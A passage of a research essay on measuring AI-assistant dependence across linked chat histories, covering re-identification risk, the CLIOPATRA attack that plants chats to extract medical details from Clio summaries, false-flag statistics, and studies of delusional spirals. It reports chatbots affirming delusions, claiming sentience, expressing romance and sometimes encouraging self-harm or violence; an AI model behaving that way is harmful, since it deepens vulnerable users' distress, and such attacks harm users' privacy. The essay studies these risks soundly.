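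Some chats identify their author on their own. Tamkin and colleagues found private information, such as a résumé or the name of a small business, in about 10% of raw conversations. If each of Nora's forty chats independently had a 10% chance of containing such information, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^40, or 98.5%. The real figure would be lower, because some people share such details often and others never do. But in a linked history, one résumé is enough to put her name on the other 39 chats, including those about her boyfriend.

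In 2006, reporters had to read search logs and make phone calls to identify a user. A language model can list the identifying clues in a year of someone's chats in minutes, then compare them with public profiles. Anthropic assumes in its planning that anyone who tries to identify its users will have access to the most capable models.

A linked history also shows things the person never typed. If someone asks about nausea in March, maternity leave in April and small apartments in May, a reader can guess at a pregnancy and perhaps a separation, although no single chat mentions either. The order and timing of the chats matter as much as the words. A researcher would also need the order and timing to detect drift in the person's judgment, so removing them to protect the person's privacy would remove much of the reason for linking the chats.

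The history also includes other people, whom Nora's consent wouldn't cover. Her boyfriend and her friend Ana never agreed to this, and forty chats give a detailed but one-sided account of his behavior.

### A label can harm someone even when it is wrong

Scoring user histories produces a judgment about each person, such as "severely dependent", that would be sensitive even without the underlying chats. An employer might see it as a reason not to trust someone with decisions, and a former partner could use it in a custody dispute. The scores would also identify people who are likely to do what an assistant suggests, which would interest advertisers and fraudsters.

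Anthropic similarly argues that the standard for privacy depends on how sensitive the information is. Narrowing a group of people who like swimming to twenty candidates does little harm, but doing the same to people who want advice on ending a relationship is much more serious. By that reasoning, a table of dependent users would need stronger protection than an equally long table of people who ask for recipes.

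Many of the labels would also be wrong. If 1 user in 650 is severely affected and a model correctly clears 99% of everyone else, it would wrongly label about six people for every affected user. Researchers who publish only a total can estimate this error from a hand-checked sample and subtract it. They can't correct individual records this way, because they still wouldn't know which of the seven people is affected.

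A dependence rating could also outlast the chats it was based on. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. If a provider stored dependence ratings on the same terms, a user who challenged one in the fourth year would have nothing to show that it was mistaken, because the chats would be gone.

However, a provider can't help users it refuses to label. OpenAI's short safety notes, for example, are useful only because they connect one user's chats. Researchers need the labels only to count them, and could delete them once they had a total.

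### Courts can demand what a company stores

A court order can override a company's data retention policy. In 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs as possible evidence in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against the company. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, OpenAI confirmed that since mid-May it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats, which it would normally have erased. Users who thought they had deleted a conversation were angry to learn that a copy still existed. OpenAI told them that deleted chats leave its systems within 30 days "unless we are required to retain" them for legal or security reasons.

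OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. In November, the magistrate judge ordered the company to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, written by users who were not parties to the case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The lawyers in that case wanted evidence of copied articles, so a sample of separate conversations was enough. In a dispute about a chatbot's effects on its users, lawyers would be more interested in their full histories, and a table of dependence scores would be among the first things they asked for. Some medical researchers in the United States hold certificates of confidentiality, which allow them to refuse to disclose participants' records in court. A company that analyzes its own logs doesn't get one automatically.

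Leaving chats unlinked may do little to protect users, because the provider stores chats by account anyway. A court that can demand a sample of conversations can also demand everything from one account, and a hacker who reached the main database would find every history already assembled. Linking for research adds risk mainly when it creates new copies or labels, extends storage, or lets more people see the data. A provider could avoid most of that risk by doing the work inside its existing systems and deleting the intermediate results, but published findings could still leak private information.

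### How well published summaries protect people

Anthropic's research tool publishes descriptions of clusters, and two studies have tested how much such descriptions can reveal. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) used 3,000 synthetic chats to test summaries that quote from conversations. Planted strings such as fake email addresses appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. None appeared once Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically removed identifiers, but 22 of the 54 clusters were then too small to publish.

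*CanaryBench* does not test Clio, which instructs a model to describe each cluster in its own words, but Mehta's discussion of the limits applies to linked data. Automatic removal finds email addresses and phone numbers but misses descriptions in a summary that identify someone, as the four details identified Nora. A minimum of 25 conversations does not guarantee 25 people, because Nora's forty chats could fill a cluster by themselves. Clio avoids this by also requiring a minimum number of accounts.

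*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the researchers attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They tested whether an outsider who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn that person's illness from the published cluster descriptions. The attack revealed the person's medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic medical chats they targeted, and it was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

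The 65% is a best case for the attacker, not an estimate of the risk to real Claude users. The target chats were synthetic, and the share of vulnerable chats fell when Annamalai and colleagues analyzed more chats. Still, the result makes Anthropic's earlier audit less reassuring. In that audit, a model found no private information in any cluster description, but the conversations were ordinary ones and nobody was trying to extract anything.

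Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. The company questioned how feasible such an attack would be but acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better detection of sensitive content and tighter access to the system. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough without formal privacy guarantees, because there is a limit to how reliably a model can remove identifying details.

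If Clio grouped whole histories, a leak of this kind would be worse. While a successful attack on a single chat reveals one illness, an attack on a summary of someone's year could also reveal the divorce and debts they discussed in other chats.

### Outside researchers get access, but not to histories

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes the company's first attempt to let outsiders use the tool that Tamkin and colleagues built, now called Anthropic Insights. Three groups designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. They were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do.

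The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. They first tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff then reviewed the questions. Anthropic's researchers read every cluster description before passing it on, and withheld or edited under 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly ones that showed how users had got around safeguards. Under the agreements, Anthropic could object to a publication over privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy, but not because a finding was inconvenient.

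The Stanford group's early results concern who is in charge, as does the Claude study. In over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affected others or would be hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. These figures describe single conversations, so they can't show whether someone who set the direction in April still did in May.

The sampling periods Anthropic chose for METR fell on either side of a model release, which let METR compare coding sessions before and after it. Early results suggest that newer models save users more time, though the mix of users may also have changed with the release.

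None of the three studies followed people from one conversation to another. Claude answered each question about one conversation at a time, and Anthropic says it might support longitudinal research in the future. Anthropic also gives the lack of links between conversations as a reason why the published data are safe. Each study drew its own random sample from its own period, so an outsider gains little by combining their data. The company writes that it would reconsider this judgment if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time.

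Before the release, Anthropic gave the published clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London rather than hiring new auditors to review the conversations. Researchers there had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with the offer of more, to identify a user or break the protections in some other way. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

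A higher minimum would make the tool less useful for studying rare harms. At the rates in the Claude study, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 with severe reality distortion potential and about 40 with severe action distortion potential. If Anthropic required at least 50 users per group, the severe action distortion cases would not appear in the results without a larger sample.

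Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. The Imperial researchers worked from finished clusters, but the attack depends on planting chats before Clio analyzes them. Anthropic had judged such an attack impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know when the company was collecting its sample or what the researchers were asking, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. It had also concluded that a dishonest researcher could do little, because researchers never run the tool themselves.

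Annamalai and colleagues worry about an attacker who both knows the questions in advance and plants chats. Anyone can plant chats, and a researcher on the project, or an acquaintance of one, would also know the questions. Part of Anthropic's argument would not hold against such an attacker. Sampling would still offer protection, but how much depends on how many chats the attacker can insert. Annamalai and colleagues think that number could be large, since others have claimed that malicious users already send chats to Claude in bulk.

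## What can a provider learn by grouping conversations by user?

The outside researchers who worked with Anthropic's data got results about single conversations, but the company could link each person's conversations without anyone reading them. In user-level aggregation, a provider groups conversations by user inside its own systems and releases only statistics over many users. It could then report how many people show a pattern and whether it grows in the same people over time.

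### From chats to a published figure

Anthropic would need five steps to find out how many people hand over more of their decisions to Claude as the months pass.

1. The company picks accounts at random, takes all their conversations from the period, and has a model rate each conversation separately. Each chat becomes a short row with a date, a subject and a few severity ratings.
2. It replaces the account number in each row with a pseudonymous key. A computer makes the key by scrambling the account number together with a secret random value, so one account always gets the same key, and nobody without the secret can work out whose it is.
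3. It gathers the rows that share a key and reduces them to one summary per person, such as the share of chats rated moderate or severe.
4. It deletes the secret, the keys and the rows, and keeps only the list of summaries.
5. It publishes counts and averages over large groups of people.

The model rates each chat before the provider groups the chats by user, so the provider joins only the ratings, not the texts. But the model still sees one chat at a time, and each of Nora's 40 chats would still score none or mild. Joining the ratings helps only if the provider keeps the mild ones, and it helps more if the model also records details that mean little in one chat, such as whether the user gave her own opinion before asking. If Nora described the same quarrel differently in March and in May, the ratings would not show it, because a reader would have to compare the two texts.

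A year-long study would have to keep the keys for a year, but it wouldn't have to keep every row. To fit a straight line through a person's ratings, a provider needs only five running totals: the number of chats (n), the sum of their dates (Σt), the sum of the squared dates (Σt²), the sum of the ratings (Σy), and the sum of each rating multiplied by its date (Σty). The slope is then

(nΣty − ΣtΣy) ÷ (nΣt² − (Σt)²).

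The provider could update these totals each week and delete that week's rows.

Rare outcomes call for a large sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports nothing on groups of fewer than 100 users. If 1 user in 650 were severely affected, a provider that followed the same rule would need about 65,000 users to report on them. At 200 conversations each, that is 13 million conversations to rate. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At that rate, 13 million would cost about $6,300. Careful ratings by a larger model would cost more, but the cost is unlikely to stop a large provider.

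### Four ways to summarize one person

The third step determines what the study can find. The table compares four summaries for four invented people, each with 40 chats over ten weeks.

| Person | Any moderate or severe chat? | Share of chats rated mild or above | Weekly slope of a straight line fitted to that share | Areas of life in which they ask for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, who gradually stops giving her own view | No | 80% | About +10 points (the share jumps from 0% to 100% in week three) | 1 |
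| A man who has asked for verdicts on his girlfriend since the first week | No | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| A woman with one severe chat, on the night of a breakup | Yes | 2.5% | About 0 | 1 |
| A man who asks for one small decision a week, on something new each time | No | 25% | 0 | 10 |

If a provider counts users who have had at least one moderate or severe chat, it will count only the woman with the bad night. That rule is right for harm that a single conversation can do, such as leading someone to send a message they regret, but it misses people whose reliance consists entirely of small requests.

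Using the share of chats, a provider would find both Nora and the man who always asks for verdicts, but couldn't tell them apart. The share is also misleading for light users, since one mild chat out of two gives 50%. A provider would have to set a minimum number of chats, which would leave out people who hardly use the assistant.

The slope over time separates Nora from the man who hasn't changed, but it would miss anyone who became dependent before the study began. Slopes are also noisy, and about half would be above zero even if nobody were changing. To see how much of the spread is chance, researchers can shuffle the dates of each person's chats, fit the lines again, and compare the two sets of slopes. The slopes are evidence that people change only if more of them are steep in the real data than in the shuffled data.

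A provider can detect reliance that spreads without deepening by counting the areas of life in which a person uses the assistant. This count grows with the number of chats, so a fair comparison would use the same number of chats from each person's early and late weeks. Questions across many areas are not evidence of dependency by Sharma and colleagues' standard, so a provider would do better to count only the areas in which someone asks the assistant to decide. New areas can also have ordinary causes, such as a baby or a move to another city.

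### How false alarms pile up

Every rating model makes mistakes, and joining conversations gives each person more chances to be the victim of one. Suppose the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, or one in 1,000. For someone with n conversations, all harmless, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

An unaffected user with 200 conversations has about an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If 1 user in 650 were affected, a rule that counts anyone with a single flag would pick up about 118 unaffected users for each affected one. The table shows the share of unaffected users the model would wrongly count under stricter rules, assuming its mistakes are independent.

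| Conversations per person | One flag or more | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 8.0% |

Users with more conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake, so a rule that counts a user as affected after one flag would show heavy users to be more "affected" than light users even if nobody was affected. This is a serious problem for research on dependence, where a link with heavy use is one of the main things researchers look for.

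Subtracting the expected errors from the total doesn't make the one-flag rule reliable, because a hand-checked sample of ordinary size can't measure the error rate precisely enough. If the true error rate were 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the share of people wrongly counted would be 16.5% instead of 18.1%. That difference of 1.6 percentage points is about ten times the share of people who are really affected.

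The weekly shares of users that OpenAI published in October 2025 seem to count anyone with at least one flagged message. Chatterji and colleagues report 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. At that volume, a model that wrongly flagged one message in 17,000 would put 0.15% of users in the count, which is the entire share that OpenAI reports for heightened emotional attachment. Those errors would be only about a fifth of the messages flagged for attachment. So if the real signs came from very few people, most of the flagged messages could be correct even though most of the counted users were flagged by mistake. OpenAI doesn't give the error rate, so readers can't tell how close the figures come to this extreme.

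The simplest remedy is to require repeated flags. For someone with 200 conversations, requiring three flags cuts the chance of a false alarm from 18% to 0.11%. The threshold has to rise with use, and a person with 1,000 conversations would need six flags to bring that chance below 0.1%. Repetition also distinguishes dependence from a bad day, so the stricter rule fits the question better, though it would miss the woman with one severe chat.

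A provider can also raise the threshold for flagging a conversation, for example by counting only severe ratings. This misses more real cases, but linking conversations by user makes up for much of the loss. If the model catches only half of severe conversations, a user with ten of them still has a 94.5% chance of being flagged at least three times. A study that scores conversations separately would report half the true rate.

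Having a second model check the flagged conversations takes little compute, because there are few of them. If the second model missed one in 20 of the first one's mistakes, the one-flag error at 200 conversations would fall from 18% to 1%. The calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes, but they may well make the same ones. Both could wrongly flag chat after chat from a novelist who asks for help with scenes of obsessive love, and requiring three flags wouldn't prevent that.

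Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, met the same problem inside conversations, since a long conversation is more likely than a short one to contain at least one message that a model misreads. Their correction asks what would happen if every conversation had the same length. If a conversation has N messages, m of them flagged, they calculate the chance that a random draw of K messages would include a flagged one:

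1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. The heaviest users then scored somewhat lower than before, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

The formula would work just as well with a user's conversations in place of messages. If K is 10, someone with one flagged chat out of 200 scores 5%, and someone with 20 flagged chats out of 200 scores 66%. Every user is effectively scored on ten chats, so false alarms add about 1% to the average score of both heavy and light users.

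### Three months of ChatGPT voice users

OpenAI has run a study close to this procedure. Phang and colleagues published it together with the randomized trial by Fang and colleagues. OpenAI staff analyzed the logs, starting in late 2024 and covering about three months. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to lead to more emotional use.

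Each day, the researchers added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users". Anyone who entered the group stayed in it until the study ended. For comparison, the researchers drew a random sample of voice mode users.

A model rated the transcripts of the voice conversations using 25 classifiers, each a prompt with a yes-or-no question. The model started with five broad questions, on loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If the answer to any relevant broad question was yes, it went on to narrower ones, such as whether the user shows distress when the chatbot is unavailable or whether the assistant uses a pet name. Across the whole log analysis, the model made about 36 million ratings of more than 3 million conversations. Staff linked the ratings using OpenAI's internal user identifiers and stored no conversation text for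 the study.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and triggered some more than twice as often. The researchers also calculated the share of flagged conversations for each of about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users had a share near zero or below 1%. Only the top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a small number had more than half of their conversations flagged.

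This is direct evidence of the clustering that a rate per conversation can't show. Phang and colleagues conclude that effects on so few people may disappear in an average or a random sample of the whole platform. All 6,000 were heavy users of one feature, so we can't tell from this result how common such people are among all ChatGPT users.

To measure change over time, the researchers calculated each person's daily share of flagged conversations and fitted a line to it. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the power users. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but they rose for a small group of people. The researchers say that users in general did not shift significantly, and that they know too little about the exceptions to tell whether the chatbot or an event in the person's life was responsible.

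The slopes are hard to interpret for two reasons. People entered the study on one of their heaviest days of use, and if those days were also more emotional, their scores would tend to fall afterwards even if their habits stayed the same. This could explain some of the downward slopes and hide some real increases. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the enrollment rule may bias what they observed. They don't report how many rising slopes chance alone would produce, so the size of the rising group is uncertain.

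The study also counted only voice conversations, although power users typed more than other people too. Someone who began confiding by text instead of voice would seem to have lost interest. The classifiers look for emotional cues and don't detect whether the user argues with the assistant, follows its advice or lets it decide. Nora's later chats, with their unemotional questions about when to reply, might not have triggered any of them.

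The study also compared conversation ratings with pop-up survey answers for about 400 users who spoke mostly English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged for loneliness, dependence and similar signs. A provider can therefore check its ratings of conversations against what users say about themselves, at least for the few who answer a survey.

### Sorting users by when they joined

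A provider can learn something about how use changes over time without linking each user's conversations, by noting when the sender of each message first used the product. Chatterji and colleagues classified one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and sorted the results by the quarter in which the user had started.

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. This share was higher among newer users than among those who had joined earlier, so newcomers could explain part of the rise. But the share also rose within every group of users who had joined at the same time, and the earliest group's share stayed very close to the overall share. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that existing users' changing habits explain most of the shift. Hicke and Tomlinson found the opposite for Bing Copilot, where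 newcomers accounted for most of the change in traffic. The two studies measured different things on different products, so neither finding carries over to disempowerment.

The average for a sign-up group can change even when none of its members change, because people leave. Chatterji and colleagues report that messages per weekly active user grew in every sign-up group. Take a group in which half the people send one message a day and the other half send five, for an average of three. If everyone in the first half quits, the average among those still active rises to five, although nobody is sending more messages. Departures probably don't explain all of the growth in ChatGPT use, because the earliest users' total message volume was also higher in mid-2025 than ever before, and people leaving can't raise a total.

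For a separate analysis of about 130,000 users, the researchers sampled up to six messages from each person. The cap stops heavy users from dominating the averages, but the researchers can learn almost nothing about how any one user changed from six messages over 14 months.

### One coarse fact about the account

A provider can attach one fact about the account, such as the sign-up date, to each conversation without linking the conversations to each other. Anthropic (2026) did this with sign-up dates in *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, it was the first report in the series to analyze how long people had been using the product.

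In a week of conversations from February 2026, Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was 3 points when comparing conversations about the same task, and 4 points after also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use. People who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users.

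Long-standing users were also much less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work on it with Claude step by step. This is weak evidence against the idea that people delegate more as they grow used to an assistant. However, Anthropic points out that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that its data leave out people who joined a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. The measure of success may also mislead here, because a user who has stopped arguing with Claude may have smoother conversations, which a model could easily rate as successful.

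Sharma and colleagues could have attached account age to their 1.5 million conversations and compared rates of disempowerment potential between newer and older accounts. The comparison would have been hard to interpret because users who stay may differ from those who leave. Suppose that, of 100 new users, ten have disempowerment potential in 20% of their chats and the other 90 in 1%, for an average of 2.9%. If nine of the ten but only 30 of the 90 are still there after a year, the average rises to 5.4% even though no user's rate has changed.

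It would also help to know whether the account was still active a year later. The provider could then look again at the first year's conversations, but only those of people who stayed. In the example, their average was already 5.4% at the start, so the apparent rise disappears. The provider has to wait a year and look the accounts up again, but never has to examine two chats together.

Each added fact also makes people easier to identify, and even one fact can do this if it is too precise. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, 32 months after its launch, so an average of about eight of those users joined each second. A sign-up time recorded to the second would therefore narrow the author of a message down to about eight accounts, and adding the country and an age band would often leave only one. A provider that stored such times would unintentionally link each user's messages.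 Storing only the month or quarter of sign-up avoids this.

### What logs add, and who can check them

The main advantage of logs is that they include people whom recruited studies miss. Few participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues chatted much beyond the required minimum, whereas OpenAI's log analysis covered several thousand of the heaviest users of voice mode, who used it by choice. Logs also record the day someone stops using the chatbot, which two surveys a year apart, like those of Zhang and colleagues, can't show.

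A provider cannot see what someone does after closing the chat, including whether Nora still talks to Ana. Phang and colleagues note that OpenAI also lacks basic information about its users, such as gender and earlier experience with AI. In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and adds a survey of users to fill the gap.

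Consent is the weakest point. People whose chats a provider analyzes have accepted its terms of service, but few will have thought about a study of their dependence. Phang and colleagues write that users should be informed of, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being, and they obtained explicit consent for the trial. They did not apply this rule to the logs, because observing people there was not an experiment. The distinction is reasonable for physical and emotional risk, since watching changes nothing for the person. But someone who would refuse to join a study of lonely users might object just as strongly to having a model rate their loneliness every day for three months.

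Chatterji and colleagues partly respected such objections by excluding anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their chats. But opting out of training is a poor substitute for choosing whether to be included in research. The exclusion also removes the most cautious users, who may be less likely to rely on an assistant, so the remaining sample could look more dependent than users as a whole.

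Nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. This matters because small decisions can change the results a lot. For someone with 200 chats, the choice between one flag and three changes the number of false alarms by a factor of 160. A provider that wanted a reassuring figure could get one in many ways that look honest. OpenAI has published the prompts for its emotional classifiers, and Chatterji and colleagues released classifications of 100,000 messages from the public WildChat collection, so others can check how the rating works. They still can't check which users the company chose, which days it covered or which results it left out.

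*How People Use ChatGPT* describes an arrangement that might be a model for outside control. To compare occupations, the researchers matched users with job data that a vendor had gathered from public sources. They could do this only in a data clean room, which lets two parties run calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. Six co-authors had to approve each query, then the outside partner had to approve the code, and the system returned only results that covered at least 100 people. A university or regulator could hold the same veto over queries about dependence, and keep a record of every query the company ran, including unpublished ones.

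### Counting people and finding them

User-level aggregation deletes the keys because a count doesn't need them. A provider that wants to help the affected people does need them, and it has to be right about each person as well as about the total. If the rule of three flags for people with 200 conversations caught all of the 1 in 650 who are severely affected, it would pick out about 0.27% of users, including the 0.11% who are false alarms. Researchers could correct the total for these errors, but if a provider contacted everyone the rule picked out, about four in ten of them would not be severely affected.

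Providers already trace individual users when they fear violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account or a conversation, which trained staff then review along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time. OpenAI may ban the user and close their other accounts, and it notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if the teenager appears to be in acute distress. This is the opposite of user-level aggregation, because it aims to find one person and have staff read what they wrote.

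Hardly anyone would want the same treatment for a user who asks an assistant too often what to text. Wrongly flagging someone as dependent would be insulting, and even if the flag were right, the dependence might be none of the company's business. People who expected staff to review their habits might also stop confiding in the assistant, including those who have nobody else to talk to.

A milder intervention changes only how the assistant responds, without involving human staff. Anthropic has said that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and that user-level study could help it recognize sustained patterns, which points in this direction. The short safety notes that OpenAI announced in May 2026, which carry facts from one conversation into later ones, are a working example. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, the notes raised the rate of safe responses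 by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Graders gave the notes an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. These are OpenAI's own figures, from scenarios it designed to be difficult, and it doesn't say what share of responses was safe before.

The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks, and doesn't mention dependence. Disempowerment would be harder to handle. A suicidal crisis produces a few facts worth remembering, but Nora's chats contain no single fact that a note could record. The assistant would need a tally, such as that she asked it to make 20 decisions in five weeks and never gave an opinion of her own. It could then ask what she thinks before it answers. A mistake would do little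 harm, because the worst result is an unnecessary question.

Users might not welcome it. According to Anthropic, people in potentially disempowering conversations usually ask for verdicts and scripts themselves, and rate the answers highly at the time. It also doubts that changing the model will be enough, and recommends teaching users to notice when they are leaving a judgment to the AI. A provider could help Nora notice this by showing the tally only to her, much as a phone shows its owner their weekly screen time.

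The provider would still have to keep such a tool separate from its research. If one system both counted dependent users and responded to them, the provider could never delete the keys, and a promise to study only broad patterns would mean little. With separate systems, researchers who found 100 severely affected people could not contact them, so the provider needs to decide before the study starts whether it would accept that.

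## What would a consented panel add, and whom would it miss?

A consented panel is a group of people who agree to let researchers follow them over time, through surveys, chat logs or both. The logs come from data donation, in which users export their own chat history and give it to the researchers. Unlike researchers who see only totals over many users, those running a panel can ask its members what they value, what they did after a chat ended and whether they now regret it.

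### What each part of a panel would measure

Beliefs, value judgments and actions need different kinds of evidence, so a panel built to study disempowerment would collect several kinds alongside the donated logs.

| Part of the panel | Axis it serves best | What it shows that logs alone can't |
|---|---|---|
| First interview on values and habits | Value judgment | What the person cared about, and whom they consulted, when they joined |
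| Surveys or interviews every few weeks | Beliefs | What the person believes now, including things they never type |
| Tasks done without AI | Value judgment and beliefs | Whether the person can still reach a view and give reasons for it |
| Follow-up on decisions | Action | Whether the person acted on the advice, and how they see it a year later |

The first interview fills the biggest gap because it records what each user values. Sharma and colleagues had no such record, and they found no actualized distortion of value judgments. Suppose Nora, the invented user who stops giving her own opinions, says when she joins that broken promises matter a lot to her. Ten weeks later, she lets another cancellation pass because the assistant called it trivial. An interviewer could ask whether broken promises still matter to her. If she says they do, her judgment of the cancellation has departed from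 her own values. If she says she has thought about it and now cares less, she may have changed her mind, and the interviewer can ask why.

Beliefs are harder to test, because someone has to know the truth. Researchers could ask people to predict things that can be checked later, such as whether a job application will succeed or a sister will come to a wedding. A person whose picture of their own life is becoming less accurate should make worse predictions. Each person would have to make many of them, since one wrong prediction is weak evidence.

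Luettgau and colleagues asked people after two or three weeks whether they had followed the AI's advice. A panel could ask the same question after six months or a year, when regret has had time to appear. The donated logs would show what the assistant had recommended and whether a new opinion appeared first in its messages or in the person's own.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) combines chat logs with a survey. It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also answered an eight-question depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of their conversations about mental health (5.7%, against 3.1% for the other participants) and a larger share between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2% against 9.7%). They also returned to mental health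 in more separate months. ChatGPT recommended professional help about equally often in both groups. The researchers point out that someone who returns month after month for support can look ordinary in any single exchange.

The same data predicted individuals' symptoms poorly. The best language-based model missed about half of the people who had symptoms, and only 34% of the people it picked out had them, compared with 25% of all participants. The histories typically covered 13 active months, but participants answered the questionnaire only once, about the previous two weeks, so Sehgal and colleagues can't tell whether people sought more support before or after their mood fell. A panel that repeated the questionnaire could show which came first.

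Logs can also correct self-reports. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific. Asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. An indirect method that hides each person's answer gave 14%, so embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low figure. Among 408 other workers who used ChatGPT weekly and had donated their histories, the researchers found that 68% had used it this way at least once. Only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, but that difference explains only part of the gap. People may forget a single use or not count it.

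This finding also suggests that panel members might use AI on tasks meant to be done without it. Workers had help from ChatGPT in only 1% of 712,930 submissions, but 5% of workers accounted for 64% of those cases, and heavier daily users were much more likely to be in that group. In a panel, the people who rely most on an assistant would be the most likely to use it when tested on how they manage without it. The risk of losing pay did not deter workers, because researchers paid for all 60 submissions that visibly broke a ban on AI. A panel would do better to run these tasks in person or on a video call.

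### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Researchers have already used donated logs to study severe harm closely. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied people whose beliefs had lost touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited volunteers to complete an online survey and upload their logs. They recruited through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. More logs came from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants. In some cases, relatives shared the logs.

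The researchers dropped logs that weren't in English, couldn't be parsed or showed no sign of delusions. This left 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One person accounted for 31% of the messages, and five people gave only one conversation each.

A team that included a psychiatrist read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, later refined to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, mental health, and self-harm or violence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those on harm and a few others.

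The table gives some of the rates. Each is an average of the participants' own rates, so the person with 31% of the messages counts no more than anyone else.

| Code | Share of that side's messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% |
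| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% |

About half of the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discussed the chatbot's sentience. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same point. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

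Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases and encouraged self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Some of the figures that Moore and colleagues published conflict. They put the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. They report romantic interest from all 19 users and also from 15, which is the number who sent at least five such messages. They say that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but also give 17%, which elsewhere is the share in which it discouraged violence. The intended figure is probably a third. That figure is still weak, because only two participants sent five or more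 violent messages, and human raters agreed with the model on only 3 of 10 replies it had labeled as facilitating violence.

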